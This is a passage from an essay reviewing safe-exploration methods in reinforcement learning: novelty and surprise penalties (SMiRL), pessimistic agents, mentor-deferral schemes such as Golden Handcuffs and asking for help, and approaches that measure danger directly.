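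This design depends heavily on García and Fernández's assumption that every damaging situation is unknown to the program. In the parking task, their program learned to copy the controller without a collision, and after 40 to 50 attempts it rarely needed the controller's help. They describe only this copying stage as completely safe. To improve on the controller, the program has to enter situations where accidents can happen. They recommend starting with tiny random changes and increasing them until the policy is accurate or the damage becomes high, so the final limit on exploration is damage rather than novelty.

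A more recent design measures safety separately. The agent in *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) starts in an area where a safe action is always available, and explores outwards towards a goal. A safety function assigns a level of danger to every situation, and anything above a known limit counts as unsafe. The paper assumes that this function changes smoothly, so measurements in one place help predict the danger nearby. Such a robot could turn back from a 30-degree slope because the measured danger was approaching the limit, even if it was already familiar with slopes.

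### When familiar situations are the safe ones

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) reports the most encouraging experiments on penalties for surprise. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that its own model assigns to its current situation. The reward is −0.7 for a situation with a probability of one half and −6.9 for one with a probability of one in a thousand. This reward has no rising arm, so the agent always does best by seeking what is familiar.

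Berseth and colleagues tested it in games and simulations where trouble arises even if the agent does nothing. In *Tetris*, blocks pile up unless the player clears them. In two scenarios from the shooting game *Doom*, enemies throw fireballs. Simulated humanoid robots had to stay upright beside a cliff, on a treadmill, or on a pedestal while objects hit them.

An agent penalized for surprise, with no reward for winning or surviving, learned to play *Tetris* almost perfectly, dodge fireballs, and brace itself at the edge of a cliff. Agents rewarded for novelty stacked the blocks in ever more varied patterns and jumped off the cliff. In harder tasks, adding the penalty for surprise to an ordinary reward also sped up learning and reduced falls or deaths.

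These results show that avoiding surprise can protect an agent when harm disrupts a stable routine. They don't show that an agent will avoid a danger the first time it encounters it, because these agents learned over many games and could fail repeatedly in training. The reward also wouldn't discourage a harm that left everything calm and predictable. For example, a robot stuck at the bottom of a pit might earn a good reward for lying still.

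The same penalty can keep an agent in danger, as it did in one of the tests, a haunted house. Enemies chase the agent at one end of a map, and a safe room lies at the other end, behind doors that change position from game to game. The agent must go through more surprise before it reaches safety. With the penalty alone, it didn't explore enough to find the room, but it succeeded when Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting new places.

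The benefits also depend on how unstable the surroundings are. In a static world, an agent can keep surprise low by doing almost nothing. Berseth and colleagues compared how varied an agent's experience became when it was rewarded for familiarity, rewarded for novelty, or acted at random. They concluded that their method should work poorly on most Atari games, which are commonly used to test reinforcement learning.

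### Penalties for novelty with someone to ask

Some theorists defend penalties for novelty as a safety measure, partly because thorough exploration is dangerous. According to *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), an agent that explores enough to guarantee the best possible long-run performance is doomed if its world contains traps. An agent rewarded according to a Wundt curve has a similar incentive to keep exploring, because every safe place eventually becomes dull.

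*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that considers many possible models of the world. The agent selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95%, and judges each plan by the worst result any of them predicts. Cohen and Hutter write that the purpose of this pessimism is "to discourage novelty".

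Suppose two models survive the selection. A familiar plan is worth 0.5 in both, while an untested plan is worth 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. The pessimistic agent values the untested plan at 0.1 and chooses the familiar one. It rejects the untested plan because the models disagree about the outcome, so evidence that the plan works well could restore its value, but simply looking at it many times would not.

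In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) assign negative value to novelty because they see it as a sign of two dangers. An agent in a new situation may misjudge what its actions will do, and its reward may no longer match what its designers wanted.

Their agent receives real rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a terrible reward of −L is also possible. Long experience of good rewards makes −L seem unlikely in ordinary circumstances. When something unprecedented happens, past experience can't exclude the possibility that every later reward will be −L. If the agent gives this a probability of q, the best value it can expect is

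1 − (L + 1)q

A trusted mentor takes control whenever the expected value drops to −1 or lower. If L is 999, a probability of one in 500 is enough to trigger this.

Ebtekar and Cohen measure novelty by the length of the shortest computer program that reads the agent's history and stops at exactly the present moment. The shorter the program, the more novel the moment. "Stop the first time an alarm rings" is a short instruction, so the first alarm is novel. An uneventful moment may have no description much shorter than the number that gives its position in a long history. They prove that if L is large enough for a given kind of event, the agent will never cause that kind of event until a mentor has done so. Each additional bit needed to describe the event doubles the required L. They also prove that the agent's performance catches up with its best mentor's, while it hands over control less and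 less often.

This is a stronger defence than anyone has given for the Wundt curve, and it relies on features the curve lacks. The agent evaluates an action before taking it, and the possible loss can be as large as the designer likes. The agent comes to accept a new kind of event through a mentor's example rather than mere exposure, and it gets no special reward for moderate novelty.

The guarantee applies to an ideal agent that would need more computation than any computer can perform, so a real version could only approximate it. It also requires a safe mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent doesn't distinguish good novel events from bad ones, which prevents it from taking some harmless actions. The same rule that prevents disasters can also prevent the agent from achieving outcomes that require more skill than any mentor has.

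*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) explains why an agent needs some outside source of information. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. If it avoids both, it gives up the high reward, and if it tries one, it may get the low reward permanently. Both actions are equally new, so a novelty penalty of any size is the same for both.

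Their agent asks a mentor what to do when a situation is far from its past experience, and applies the answer to similar situations. They prove that under certain assumptions the agent's performance approaches the mentor's and its requests for help become rare, even when some errors are permanent.

Distance becomes a less efficient guide as situations become more complicated. In Plaut and colleagues' guarantee, the total shortfall compared with the mentor grows as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), where T is time and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Halving the guaranteed average shortfall takes 16 times as long with one dimension and about four million times as long with ten. These figures come from a worst-case bound, and a real agent might do much better, but they suggest that an agent may have to take a great many small steps before everything it could meet is close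 to something it knows.

### Isn't neophobia blind to danger too?

A defender of the curve could reply that animals don't detect danger in new objects either. The mice in the arena were wary of toy bricks that never hurt them. If this neophobia still counts as caution, it seems unfair to require an artificial agent to identify real threats.

This reply is partly right. A safeguard doesn't need to be correct every time, and an agent can benefit from it without having an idea of harm. If a designer knows that strange objects in a mine are often explosive, a large penalty for approaching them is a sensible precaution even though the robot has no concept of an explosion. The robot holds back because of possible harm in the sense that this is why the designer included the penalty.

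Natural selection could adjust an animal's wariness to the dangers its ancestors faced. Most Wundt-curve agents have a penalty for high novelty that wasn't adjusted to danger in this way. Motz drew each agent's preferred novelty at random, and Saunders and Gero chose their agents' preferences to study how groups form. Any match between the falling arm and real danger would therefore be luck.

An attack would make a neophobic mouse in Shen and Dayan's model more wary, but a Wundt-curve agent can become more attracted to something that has just hurt it as it habituates. To copy the protective part of neophobia, a designer would need to add a record of the outcomes of the agent's encounters.

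### Measuring danger directly

Other researchers give the agent information about risk instead of using novelty as a proxy for it. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), the agent learns a fear response that signals danger. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* makes value estimates pessimistic by training several estimators and using the lowest estimate.

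Caution in new situations can also come from uncertainty about the reward. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) built a system that represents its uncertainty about which outcomes are good and chooses a policy that holds up well across the possibilities. The system behaved cautiously in a series of tasks where the cautious action became progressively less obvious, without being given safety rules for any of them. A novelty penalty would discourage such a system from approaching the unfamiliar thing, but wouldn't identify which of its remaining actions was cautious.

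An agent can also be too cautious. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* that the constraints used in existing methods for safe exploration often make agents overly conservative and slow to learn. Their agent learns how safe each situation is and uses this to choose its actions. In their experiments, it performed its tasks better and broke fewer safety constraints during training. Their criticism is of safety constraints in general, but it applies especially to a penalty for everything new, because much of what is new is harmless.

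*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) gives the example of a robot surveying the site of a natural disaster, where almost everything is unfamiliar. How the robot should react depends on what the new thing is, and the wrong reaction could make the mission fail. The paper suggests that models trained on very large and varied data could provide a first estimate of whether a novelty is safe and how much to trust that estimate, although they won't be right in every case.
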